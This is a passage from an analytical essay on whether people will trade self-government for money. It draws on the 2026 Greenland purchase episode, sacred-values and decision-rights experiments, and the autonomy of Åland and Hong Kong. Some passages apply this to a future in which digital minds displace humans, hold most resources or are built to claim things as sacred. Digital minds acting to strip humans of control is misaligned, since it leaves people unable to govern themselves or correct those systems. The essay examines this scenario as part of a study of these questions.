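In May a stranger calling himself "Cliff" reportedly offered a taxi driver in Nuuk, the capital, $200,000 to sign a petition for Greenland to join another country. The driver, Danny Brandt, refused and went to the police, according to Dawn (2026). Nielsen replied that Greenland's future "is not negotiated in a taxi" and "is not bought with money", Brussels Signal (2026) reported. Nobody has shown that the American government was involved.

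On 22 September the leaders of the three countries signed a security agreement in New York. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination, and it lets the United States expand its existing base and open two more. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 to 0, with seven abstentions. CNA's *Greenland parliament ratifies security deal reached with Trump* (2026) noted that some opposition members questioned the agreement's economic value. Broberg complained that Greenland had gained no economic benefit from the agreement. Even the party keenest on independence therefore wanted money too, partly to support a future state.

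The Danish parliament approved the agreement on 19 November by 109 votes to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The only remaining step before it took effect was a diplomatic note to the United States.

### Polls on joining the United States and on independence

The most useful poll dates from a year before the payment discussions. Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025) reports online interviews, conducted in Danish and Greenlandic for two newspapers, with a representative sample of 497 adults between 22 and 26 January. When asked "Do you want Greenland to leave Denmark and become part of the United States?", 6 percent said yes, 85 percent said no and 9 percent were undecided.

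Earlier that month, a poll by an American firm, Patriot Polling, had found majority support for joining the United States. EBU Spotlight, a fact-checking service run by European public broadcasters, concluded that too little was known about the poll's methods to judge its reliability.

Someone who opposed joining the United States might still welcome American investment or the chance to bargain harder with Denmark. The television station KERO reported that in the Verian poll, 45 percent saw Trump's interest as a threat and 43 percent saw it as an opportunity.

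Verian did not mention money in its question, so its poll did not measure how many people would have accepted $100,000. But the results do show that even if every undecided person had said yes, the United States would still have needed to persuade about two in five of those who said no for a majority.

Independence was much more popular. Asked how they would vote in a referendum held that day, 56 percent said yes, 28 percent no, and 17 percent did not know (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The American plan would have begun with independence, which most Greenlanders already supported, but hardly any of them wanted its final step. A vote to leave Denmark would therefore have been little evidence of whether they wanted to move closer to the United States.

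### Whether self-government has a price

Verian also found that 45 percent of Greenlanders did not want independence if it would lower their standard of living, either slightly or more seriously. If people would not trade self-government for any amount of money, a lower standard of living should not have changed their minds.

Suppose that everyone who would have voted no anyway is included in the 45 percent. That accounts for 28 points and leaves 17, who must have been people who would otherwise have voted yes or did not know. If they were all undecided, no supporter of independence had changed sides. If they were all supporters, the share who changed sides was

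17 / 56 ≈ 30 percent,

and support for independence would have fallen from 56 to 39 percent. So somewhere between none and three in ten supporters were unwilling to pay for independence with a lower standard of living. Either way, about one Greenlander in six was open to independence but not at that price. For them, at least, it was one good among several.

Some of the other 55 percent may not have known what they wanted, and others might have accepted a slight loss but not the closure of a hospital, so the poll does not show that they would all have accepted a sacrifice of any size. Some of the 28 percent may have opposed independence because they already expected it to make them poorer.

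These answers also don't show how much money Greenlanders would want in exchange for the self-government they already have. Their parliament runs schools and hospitals, and independence would add control of defence, foreign affairs and the currency. A person might refuse to give up income for these additional powers and also refuse to sell the existing ones.

Wealth also affects whether people put living standards or self-government first. Greenlanders who fear a lower standard of living need things that money can buy, such as doctors and heating, much like the one-room family on the housing curve. If they were much richer, some who put living standards first could put self-government first without any change in their underlying preferences.

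Greenlanders' refusal to join the United States is harder to interpret than the Nauruans' refusal of Curtis Island, because they may have been thinking of their health care, ties to Denmark or dislike of Trump. Support for independence is better evidence that many of them want political control, because independence would separate them from Denmark as well.

### Paying individuals for a collective right

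The right to choose Greenland's status belongs to its people as a group, so none of its roughly 57,000 people can sell a share of it. A majority could vote to join another country, but the transfer would result from the vote rather than the payments. How an outsider pays can still greatly affect the vote.

Suppose first that everyone receives $100,000 if Greenland votes to join the United States, regardless of their own vote. Someone who values self-government at more than $100,000 then has no reason to vote yes, so the result will show fairly accurately whether most voters prefer the money.

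Now suppose the buyer pays only those who promise to vote yes and can check that they do. Greenland has roughly 40,000 voters. By the Penrose-Banzhaf formula, in which the others vote as if by coin toss, each has a chance of casting the decisive vote of about

√(2 / (π × 40,000)) ≈ 1/250.

A voter who values self-government at $1 million, and cares only about money and the result, would then sell their vote for anything above

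$1,000,000 / 250 = $4,000.

The buyer could win by paying 20,001 people a little over $4,000 each, about $80 million in all, for something the voters together value at $40 billion. Everyone who sold their vote might regret the result, even though accepting the payment made sense for each of them individually. If the vote were not expected to be close, one vote would matter even less, and the price would be lower. This is a good reason for the usual bans on buying votes and for secret ballots, which prevent a buyer from checking how people voted.

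Real people often don't reason this way. One more signature on a petition would have made almost no difference to Greenland's future, yet Brandt turned down $200,000 for his. He may have thought selling it was wrong, but he may also have doubted that a stranger in his taxi had the money.

Even if everyone votes freely, people who vote no would lose their self-government if the majority accepts, and $100,000 may not be enough to compensate them. Children cannot vote, and people born after the payment would get neither the money nor a vote on the offer. A government could put some of the money in a fund for later generations, but Nauru's trust fund shows that the first generation may spend it. Ordinary majority decisions have some of these effects too, which is one reason to prefer decisions that later voters can reverse, unlike a decision to join the United States as a state.

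Members of the Sioux tribes who wanted money could not get it without their governments' consent, whereas the payments in Greenland could have bypassed an elected government that opposed the idea. Someone who thinks leaders often exaggerate their people's attachment to independence might welcome this. A referendum could also test what people want, without paying them individually.

### Money and the threat of force

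A customer who refuses a shopkeeper's offer of a coat is no worse off, but Greenlanders who refused an American payment could not be sure of keeping what they had. The week the payment story appeared, the White House press secretary said that Trump had "actively discussed" a purchase, and the White House had not ruled out military force (Sexton, 2026, *Trump 'actively' mulling Greenland purchase*). The philosopher Hillel Steiner called an offer combined with a threat a "throffer".

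A threat can make someone accept a deal they would otherwise refuse. Suppose a Greenlander values her present situation at 100, annexation with a payment of $100,000 at 20, and annexation by force at 0. Without a threat, she refuses the payment. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that the United States will take Greenland anyway, refusing is worth

100 × (1 − *q*),

and she should accept once *q* is above 80 percent. Her acceptance would then show how much she feared an invasion, and she would still prefer the life she had before. A larger payment would lower the level of fear at which she gave in.

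The law of treaties partly reflects this. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. It is less clear that economic pressure, such as Trump's tariffs, also makes a treaty void.

A weak people can sometimes make a fair bargain with a stronger one. Denmark has about a hundred times as many people as Greenland, and its grant gives Greenlanders a financial reason to stay in the Danish kingdom. But ending the grant after independence would not be the same kind of threat, because Denmark has no general duty to pay for an independent country and has recognized in law that Greenland may become one. The grant still makes independence costly, as Nathanielsen's wish to stop depending on it suggests.

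The September agreement was better for Greenland than annexation would have been, and Greenland's parliament approved it. It is harder to tell how far earlier threats influenced its terms. Bruegel pointed out in January that the 1951 defence agreement already let the United States station as many troops in Greenland as it wanted. The new agreement therefore gave Washington less additional military access than it may seem to. It also gave Greenland and Denmark written recognition of their rights.

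In return, Greenland accepted limits on its future choices. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* says the United States "may establish additional defense areas". The parties must agree on the details, and if they cannot within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then ministers. This clearly gives Greenland a say in how a new base operates, but it is less clear whether Greenland has a right to refuse one.

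The agreement has no end date. According to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026), an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the deal. Those are large commitments for a country that does not yet exist, though many Greenlanders might have chosen them anyway for protection.

By Pettit's definition, Greenlanders were still under American domination even after Trump said he would not use force, because he or a later president could reverse that decision. NATO, Congress and public opinion discourage an attack, but Greenland controls none of them. Greenland's commission on the legal steps to independence is due to report in early 2027, according to Political Wire's *Greenlanders Still Seek Independence After U.S. Deal* (2026).

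## Experiments on trading control and sacred values for money

Experiments can test offers of money, which the Greenland polls did not. Researchers describe the same deal to similar people, add a payment for some of them, and compare the reactions. When psychologists did this with Israelis and Palestinians, the payment made many people angrier. But in laboratory games, economists found that most people would give up control over decisions for a fairly small sum.

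### Peace deals with and without a payment

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all living in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers asked participants about hypothetical peace deals that each required a painful compromise.

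All the participants opposed the compromises, but some said no benefit to their people, however great, could justify one. The researchers called these people moral absolutists and said the issue had become a sacred value for them. By this test, 46 percent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred. 54 percent of the students held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred, and around 80 percent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

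Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Four of the six deals were as follows.

| Who was asked | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
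| Settlers | Israel recognizes the right of return as historically legitimate, but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
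| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Someone who weighs costs against benefits should dislike a deal less when it comes with money or peace. Settlers and students who were not absolutists reacted this way, but absolutists in all three groups became angrier and more supportive of violent resistance to the deal when the benefit was added.

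Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Among the students, a concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518). For example, if 20 percent of students would have reacted this way to the compromise alone, about 11 percent would have with the concession added. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about as much.

These concessions would have changed little in practice. All the deals already included a Palestinian state in nearly all of the West Bank, so Israel would not have lost more land by renouncing its sacred right to the area. Participants also did not think the concessions made a deal more likely to work. Some leaders seemed to reason similarly. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers in 2006 that if Israel apologized for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk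 about negotiating the right of return.

The payments may have been insultingly small. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 each. But absolutist settlers also reacted badly to the promise of lasting peace and prosperity, which would have been worth far more. Resentment at taking an enemy's money can't explain the whole effect either, because the money in the settlers' first deal came from the United States.

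Absolutists were randomly assigned to see the payment or not, so the study shows that the payment made them angrier. It does not show that holding something sacred made them react differently from the others, because the two groups may also have differed in many other ways, such as religion or trust in the other side. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check only for an effect in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach, but most results were strong enough to pass the stricter two-tailed test too.

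The study is less informative about self-government, because the deals these Palestinians rejected would have given them a state of their own and much more control over their affairs than they had. The deal over East Jerusalem comes closest to a sale of political control, but Jerusalem is also a holy city, so a refusal to give it up is as hard to interpret as the refusal over the Black Hills.

Later work suggests that the effect is not confined to religion. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran writes that he, Ginges and Medin found similar reactions in studies that also covered Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. One of the issues was Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. If a nuclear programme can become sacred, self-government presumably can too. However, the same researchers first reported the effect, so these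 results are not an independent check on it.

Other evidence suggests that some people respond to losses that affect something they value politically. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that telling Israelis what they would lose if the conflict continued had only a limited effect on their attitudes, but that a concrete threat to democracy could change the minds of non-religious Israelis. Someone who would not exchange land for money might still give up some land to preserve another political value.

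### What people give up to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people would give up to keep control of a decision, beyond what that control earned them. This is hard to measure because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect to choose better than anyone else, so the experiment had two parts.

In the first part, an owner and an agent played ten games. The owner began with the right to choose between two projects and set the effort put into the chosen one. Effort ranged from 0 to 100 and determined the percentage chance of success, but whoever made the decision paid for the effort. The owner also named a minimum effort. If the agent was willing to put in at least that much, the decision passed to the agent. Otherwise the owner kept it.

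In one game, the owner's preferred project paid her 180 points if it succeeded and 100 if it failed. An effort of 40 cost 16 points, so deciding for herself was worth on average

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116.

The agent preferred the other project, which paid the owner 140 if it succeeded and 100 if it failed. With an effort of 40 from the agent, who would bear the cost, the owner would get

0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116.

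An owner who cared only about her average earnings should therefore have been willing to hand over the decision for an effort of 40. If she insisted on 90, she required an agent to earn her 136 points on average before she would give up the decision, which is 20 points, or about 17 percent, more than she could earn herself.

She might have had other reasons, such as a dislike of risk. In the second part, the researchers therefore turned her own choices into two ordinary lotteries with no decision attached. The control lottery had the same payoffs and odds as keeping the decision. The delegation lottery had those of giving it to an agent who did only the minimum she had demanded. For each lottery she named the smallest sure payment she would accept instead, under rules that made it in her interest to answer honestly. If *K* is her figure for the control lottery and *D* is her figure for the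 delegation lottery, the intrinsic value of the decision right is

(*D* − *K*) / *K*.

If the two figures are equal, she puts no value on control for its own sake. If *D* is higher, she demanded extra compensation for giving up the decision. Across the ten games, this extra compensation averaged 16.7 percent.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found an average of 17.0 percent among 60 owners. They note that researchers in France and Japan had also found a positive value. According to Hausfeld, Fischbacher and Knoch (2020), such studies usually find that people keep decisions for longer than the costs and benefits justify.

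A simpler method gives a lower price. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) asked each participant to choose repeatedly between lotteries, to find two that the person liked equally. Choosing between these two could bring no further gain. They then asked how much the person would pay to make that choice rather than leave it to a stranger. Among 1,422 people online, the average was 5 percent of the lottery's value, or less than seven pence.

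About 54 percent of participants would pay to choose for themselves, 19 percent were indifferent, and 27 percent would pay to have the stranger choose. Freundt and colleagues think their average is lower than the 2014 figure partly because their experiment better isolated the wish to choose. In the earlier game, owners also decided how hard to work, and their decisions affected another person's earnings.

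In another experiment, with 195 people, a coin toss replaced the stranger, and the average price fell by half. Among those whose earlier choices had been most consistent, the price was not clearly above zero. Some participants may therefore have been paying to avoid having another person choose for them, which is close to what Pettit means by domination. But the stranger had no power over them beyond one small lottery, and some participants may just have disliked leaving the outcome to chance.

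### Handing a decision to AI

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants kept too many decisions for themselves, even after learning that the AI or the human agent performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Apparent distrust of machines may therefore be mostly a general wish to decide for oneself.

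*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) found the same preference among lenders in a game where borrowers chose whether to repay them. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, because they felt that the lender had made little effort.

Some people want an AI's help without giving it control. In the negotiations studied in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), many participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that acted for them, although advice did not serve them best. Most of them said they wanted to keep "full control". *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday tasks, suggests that people also hold back from delegating because they value taking part in activities such as learning and creative work. This is different from wanting authority, since someone who loves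 to cook may not mind if another person chooses the menu.

In all these studies people handed over particular tasks, and nothing obliged them to do so again. Their willingness to let an AI screen job applicants is weak evidence that they would accept living under laws that an AI makes and nobody can repeal. People may also delegate easily to current systems because they see these systems as tools with no will of their own, more like the coin than the stranger. They might be less willing to delegate to digital minds whose interests conflict with theirs.

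### Why money angers some people and persuades others

The two lines of research are consistent for people who have a strong preference but do not hold the matter sacred. Non-absolutist settlers who opposed giving up land were less opposed when the deal brought a benefit, much as a participant in the laboratory would give up a decision for enough points. But an average price means very little when a population includes both these people and absolutists. Since 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists, a deal would have needed the support of about 93 percent of the others to win a majority. Among the refugees, no payment could have won a majority without changing some absolutists' minds.

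It also matters whether the decision is the seller's alone. A woman who sells her right to pick a lottery affects hardly anyone else, but if she accepts money for Jerusalem, she gives up something that her neighbours, ancestors and grandchildren may also regard as theirs, and others may call her a traitor. Even if she privately wants the money, the offer may offend her because it invites her to betray them.

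Buffat and colleagues also tested shared decisions by having 30 pairs of owners play the same games and agree on every choice. On average, pairs valued control about as much as individuals did. The value was 8.6 percent in the 21 pairs where both members were content with how they had reached decisions, and 38.7 percent in the other nine, where someone felt excluded or gave up arguing. Quarrelling may have led people to value control more, or people who already valued it more may have quarrelled more. The second group is also small, and pairs of strangers are a poor guide to how a nation would value control.

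The stakes in the laboratory were also much smaller. Participants in Cologne earned about €25 each, and Buffat and colleagues found the same percentage when they doubled the stakes, but the doubled stakes were still small. An owner who lost one decision had another a few minutes later, whereas a people that gives up its capital may never get it back. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that when they thought their group's survival was at risk, their support for violence depended more on justice than on what violence would achieve. The laboratory games could not have raised such feelings.

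The laboratory games measured the value of one decision to people who kept control over the rest of their lives and still had a use for more money, so the prices they produced may not apply to policy C, under which humans receive 0.01 percent of resources. In the earlier formula for policy C, if control adds 16.7 percent to the value of resources, it makes up about a seventh of the total. A division with no control is then worth about 86 percent of policy A, which is below Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of more than 90 percent. If control adds 5 percent, the figure is 95 percent, which is consistent with their estimate.

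The studies also differ in whether people had money at stake. Owners in the games lost real money by holding on to decisions, while a settler could tell an interviewer that no payment would be enough without losing anything. Ginges and colleagues acknowledge that, in earlier laboratory work, people who called a value sacred often found ways to compromise when they stood to lose enough by refusing. Some absolutists might do the same if they faced a real offer. The Sioux tribes have had more money at stake, and they have refused their award since 1980. But even if people only say they would be angry, that can prevent an agreement, because leaders who expect anger may not dare to sign one.

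### Refusing a trade and having a right

None of these experiments can show what anyone is owed. Settlers who held the Land of Israel sacred and students who held Jerusalem sacred refused to give up some of the same land, and refusal alone cannot entitle both groups to it. A slave owner might also have refused every offer for his slaves, perhaps with sincere outrage, and still have had no right to keep them.

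A low price also doesn't show that people have less right to control. Someone who would sell their vote for €20 has as much right to vote as someone who would not sell it for a million. The 27 percent who would pay to let a stranger choose still have the right to choose. People who have never been allowed to run their own affairs may put a low value on doing so, but that would be a perverse reason to keep ruling them.

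If refusing to sell something were enough to create a right to it, every group would gain by declaring more things sacred. Digital minds could exploit such a rule far more easily than humans, because their makers might design trillions of them to regard all sunlight as sacred. Humans would then have no claim to any of it.

A people's refusal does matter once they have a right on other grounds, such as those Young and Stilz give for self-determination, because others then need their consent. The experiments can also help predict whether people would accept a settlement peacefully. They suggest that if humans came to regard self-government as sacred, offering them a larger share of resources instead could make agreement harder.

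The experiments also suggest that recognition might help, and an apology or a formal acknowledgement may be a large part of what some people want. But the symbolic concessions in the peace deals reduced anger without giving anyone more power. If digital minds honoured humans as their founders and apologized for displacing them, many humans might stop objecting even though they still had no vote and no court that could protect them.

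## Autonomy in the Åland Islands and Hong Kong

An apology or a formal acknowledgement protects a small people only if somebody can make the stronger side honor it. Outside powers helped negotiate promises of self-government for two territories, with very different results. The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking archipelago in the Baltic Sea, have run most of their own affairs within Finland since 1922. Hong Kong, a former British colony, returned to China in 1997 with a promise of autonomy for fifty years, but Beijing replaced its electoral system 24 years later.

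Relative size cannot explain the difference, because Åland and Hong Kong each have roughly half of one percent of the larger state's population. Åland has about 30,000 of Finland's 5.6 million people, and Hong Kong has about 7.5 million of China's 1.4 billion.

### The islanders' wish to join Sweden

Sweden lost Finland and Åland to Russia in the war of 1808–09. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders wanted to rejoin Sweden, and almost everyone who took part in two informal votes said so. Finland passed an autonomy law for them in 1920. They rejected it, and Finland arrested two of their leaders for treason. Britain then referred the dispute to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations.

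The islanders asked for a third vote to remove any doubt about what they wanted, according to a report by the League of Nations' commission of rapporteurs. The rapporteurs advised against it because they thought no state could be stable if minorities could leave whenever they liked. But they accepted that separation might be justified as a last resort if a state would not or could not protect a minority. Finland therefore had a strong reason to offer guarantees.

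On 24 June 1921 the League's Council gave Finland sovereignty over the islands, despite Sweden's protest (League of Nations, 1921). Finland promised to protect the islanders' Swedish language, culture and customs. The islanders had asked for external self-determination but received internal self-determination.

The Council also had reasons that had little to do with the islanders. The New Zealand Herald's *The Aaland Islands* (1921), written a month earlier when the outcome was already expected, mentions that Finland's own Swedish-speaking minority would have regretted losing the islands. It also suggests that the League may have feared Sweden would fortify them and command the Gulf of Bothnia.

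### What Åland decides and what Finland keeps

The present law took effect in 1993. It divides powers as follows, according to the translation in Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021).

| Åland decides | Finland decides | Finland needs Åland's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and health care | Foreign relations and defence | To build a nuclear power plant on Åland |
| Most policing | Courts and most criminal law | To evacuate residents from the islands |
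| Farming, fishing and the environment | Citizenship and family law | To apply a treaty in matters that Åland controls |
| Roads, post and broadcasting | Most taxes | To change the principles of land ownership there |

Voting for the Åland parliament requires a local status called the right of domicile. Children inherit it from a parent if they live on the islands and are Finnish citizens. Other Finnish citizens can usually get it after living there for five years if they speak adequate Swedish. People without it face restrictions on buying land and running a business.

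These rules protect the islanders' language but put their neighbours at some disadvantage. World Autonomies reports that in 2017, 8.1 percent of residents had a first language other than Swedish or Finnish, most often Romanian, Latvian or Estonian. A Latvian who has worked on Åland for twenty years cannot vote for its parliament without becoming a Finnish citizen.

The islands are also demilitarised. Russia accepted a ban on fortifying them in 1856, after the Crimean War. Ten countries, including Finland and Sweden, extended it in the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921), which also made the islands neutral in wartime.

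Neither Finland nor Åland can change the autonomy law alone. Finland's parliament must pass any change by the procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's parliament must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast. Åland's parliament has 30 members, so if all of them vote, eleven can block a change that all 200 members of the Finnish parliament support.

The Finnish president can annul an Åland law only if it exceeds Åland's powers or affects national security. The president must first ask the Supreme Court for an opinion and must act within four months. A joint body, the Åland Delegation, advises on new laws and settles some disputes over land and shipping lanes. Finland and Åland each choose two members, and the president appoints the chair in agreement with the speaker of the Åland parliament.

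Åland's autonomy costs Finland little money. Finland returns the income and corporation tax paid on Åland and gives the islands 0.47 percent of most other state revenue. If that other revenue rises by €1 billion, Åland gets another €4.7 million, and its parliament decides how to spend it. Without autonomy, Finland would have to pay for the islands' schools and hospitals.

The islanders have very little say over the matters that Finland keeps. They elect one of the 200 members of the Finnish parliament, almost exactly in proportion to their share of the population. The autonomy law gives them a veto over changes to their own status, but not over Finland's budget or foreign policy.

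### The failed reform of 2026

Both sides have long wanted to update the law. By May 2026 the preparations had lasted fifteen years, according to a request for comments from Finland's justice ministry, *Utlåtandebegäran om regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till Ålands självstyrelselag* (Oikeusministeriö, 2026).

The ministry's working group published a full draft that June in Oikeusministeriö's *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (2026). The draft would have kept the basic division of powers and the grounds for a presidential veto, but given Åland more influence over international commitments and European Union decisions. Finland's health ministry attached a dissenting opinion to the report.

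Anna-Kaisa Ikonen, the Finnish minister responsible for Åland, defended the reform in the local press. She wrote that completing it was one of her most important tasks and that it would bring self-government up to date (*Tillsammans för vi Ålands nya självstyrelselag i hamn*, Ikonen 2026).

Åland's premier, Katrin Sjögren, announced on 14 October, after meeting Ikonen, that there would be no complete revision. She said there was no agreement or will on the Finnish side to continue (Nya Åland, *Nya självstyrelselagen skjuts på framtiden*). Åland's member of the Finnish parliament argued that the legal conditions were in place and that politics had stalled the reform (Nya Åland, *Mats Löfström om stoppade självstyrelselagsrevisionen*). The parliament's constitutional committee has urged the government to press on (Nya Åland, *Grundlagsutskottet vill ha ny självstyrelselag*). In early December,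 Sjögren called the outcome a hard blow (Smeds 2026, *Lantrådet*).

The Finnish government still wants some narrower changes, which it considers important for national security. Åland has objected that the proposal leaves out parts the islands need (Henriksson 2026, *Efter haveriet*). In November the Finnish parliament was also considering a bill that would allow the compulsory purchase of property and businesses that threaten national security, on Åland as well as the mainland (Nya Åland, *Åland får nytt skydd mot nationella säkerhetshot*).

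Under the consent rule, Finland cannot reduce Åland's powers without the islanders' agreement, but it can also block any new powers they want. A small people that entrenches a good arrangement may therefore find it hard to change if it becomes outdated a few decades later.

### The promise to Hong Kong

Britain held most of Hong Kong's land on a lease that would expire in 1997, so it had little to bargain with. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, it agreed to return the whole territory. China declared that Hong Kong would have a "high degree of autonomy" except in foreign affairs and defence. The city would keep its own courts, currency, customs and finances, and Beijing would not tax it. These policies would remain unchanged for fifty years. The two governments registered the treaty at the United Nations in June 1985, as the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Joint Declaration* records.

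The people of Hong Kong had no seat at the talks and no referendum. Britain set up an office to collect their opinions, but made clear that nobody could renegotiate the text.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, turned these policies into a kind of constitution in 1990, *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*. On paper it gave Hong Kong far more autonomy than Åland has ever had, including its own currency, its own final court of appeal and the power to decide who may immigrate. But Åland's parliament must approve any change to its autonomy law, whereas the National People's Congress can amend the Basic Law by itself. Article 159 forbids amendments that contradict China's established policies on Hong Kong, but no independent court can enforce that limit against the Congress.

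### Who has the last word on the Basic Law

Article 2 of the Basic Law gives Hong Kong's courts the power of final adjudication, while Article 158 gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to interpret the law. Hong Kong courts can interpret it when they decide cases, but they must follow any interpretation the Standing Committee issues. Tam Yiu-chung, one of the drafters, told the South China Morning Post that he had known in the 1980s that this combination could cause controversy.

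The Standing Committee issued five interpretations between 1999 and 2016. The first narrowed the right of mainland-born children of Hong Kong residents to live in the city, after Hong Kong's highest court had read that right broadly. The Hong Kong government had asked for it because it feared the arrival of 1.67 million immigrants.

In 2004 the Standing Committee changed the procedure for electoral reform by issuing an interpretation of the Basic Law. The law's annexes allowed changes to the elections after 2007 "if there is a need", provided that the chief executive and two-thirds of Hong Kong's legislature agreed. The Standing Committee ruled that it would decide whether there was a need. The local legislature could still veto new proposals, but it could no longer start the process without Beijing's permission.

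The Standing Committee issued its 2016 interpretation while a local court was considering whether two legislators had taken their oaths properly, a dispute Lo (2016) describes. It ruled that anyone who deliberately took the oath insincerely would lose their seat. The court then disqualified both legislators.

The Hong Kong Department of Justice defends the system by pointing out that China's constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret all national laws, including the Basic Law. *Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau* (2019) argues that some of the committee's interpretations were illegitimate and that it should treat the Basic Law as a limit on its power. The department is probably right about Chinese law, but if one party can decide what its promise means, it can withdraw much of the promise without formally breaking it.

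### The security law and the new electoral system

In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of huge protests. Some demonstrators attacked police, and others broke into the legislature. In November, opposition candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

Beijing announced in May 2020 that it would write a national security law for Hong Kong, and the law took effect on 30 June. Hong Kong's legislature did not vote on it, and the public saw the full text only when it came into force. It punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It overrides local laws that conflict with it, and the Standing Committee has the power to interpret it.

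The legal dispute concerns two articles of the Basic Law. Under Article 18, Beijing may apply national laws in Hong Kong only on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the city's autonomy. Critics point out that under Article 23 Hong Kong was to pass laws against treason, secession and subversion "on its own". Beijing replied that national security is always a matter for the central government, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the laws Article 23 required.

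The security law also restricted what elected politicians could do with their powers. In July 2020 opposition parties held a primary election, hoping to win a majority in the legislature and vote down the budget. The Basic Law allows legislators to reject a budget and, in certain circumstances, requires the chief executive to resign if they do so twice. The courts treated the plan as a conspiracy to commit subversion, and in 2024 they sentenced 45 people to between four and ten years in prison for their part in it.

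In March 2021 Beijing changed Hong Kong's electoral system, enlarging the legislature from 70 seats to 90 and cutting the number of directly elected geographical seats from 35 to 20. A committee dominated by Beijing's supporters chooses 40 members, and professional and business groups choose the remaining 30. A separate committee vets every candidate. Turnout fell from 58 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in December 2021.

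The figure of 35 understates the loss. Before the change, about three million voters with no vote in a professional or business group also elected five members from among district councillors. With those seats included, the directly elected share fell from 57 percent to 22 percent.

### Income and votes

The next table compares the directly elected seats with the World Bank's figures for output per person, in current US dollars. It leaves out the five district council seats.

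| Year | Output per person | Directly elected seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $26,000 | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| 2004 | $25,000 | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| 2012 | $37,000 | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| 2016 | $44,000 | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| 2021 | $50,000 | 20 of 90 | 22% |

Between 1998 and 2004 income fell slightly while the elected share rose by half. Between 2004 and 2016 income rose by about three-quarters and the share stayed the same. By 2021 income had risen again, but the share had fallen by more than half.

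These figures show that a city can keep getting richer while its people lose most of their influence over who governs them. They do not show that losing votes made anyone richer. The totals are not adjusted for inflation, and they do not measure how the money was divided in a very unequal city. Output per person also dipped in 2020, when the pandemic and the aftermath of the protests hurt business.

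In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent the size of mainland China's. By 2021 it had doubled in dollar terms but was only about 2 percent the size of the mainland's. Beijing needed Hong Kong less than before, but it still benefited from the city's banks and stock exchange. That gave it good reason to protect property and the currency, but no comparable reason to protect elections. Humans with a fixed allotment beside a growing digital economy could lose bargaining power in the same way.

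### Beijing's reasons

China's government does not regard any of this as breaking a promise. In a 2014 white paper, it described Hong Kong's autonomy as power delegated by the central leadership and said the city had no residual power. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance.

Officials defended the 2021 system with the slogan "patriots administering Hong Kong". They said opponents had used elections to paralyse the government and had worked with foreign powers. They also point out that Britain never let the people of Hong Kong elect their governor and introduced direct elections to the legislature only in 1991. This history weakens Britain's standing as a critic, but it does not justify the 2021 system to Hong Kong voters, who never agreed to either system.

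The security argument justifies punishing arson and attacks on police, which no government can ignore, better than it justifies the electoral change. The courts could punish violence without reducing the number of elected seats, and the Basic Law expressly allowed the legislature to reject a budget.

### Four differences between the two settlements

| | Åland | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the basic law | The Finnish and Åland parliaments together | The National People's Congress alone |
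| Who settles disputes about it | Mainly Finland's Supreme Court and president, with a joint delegation | The Standing Committee of the Congress |
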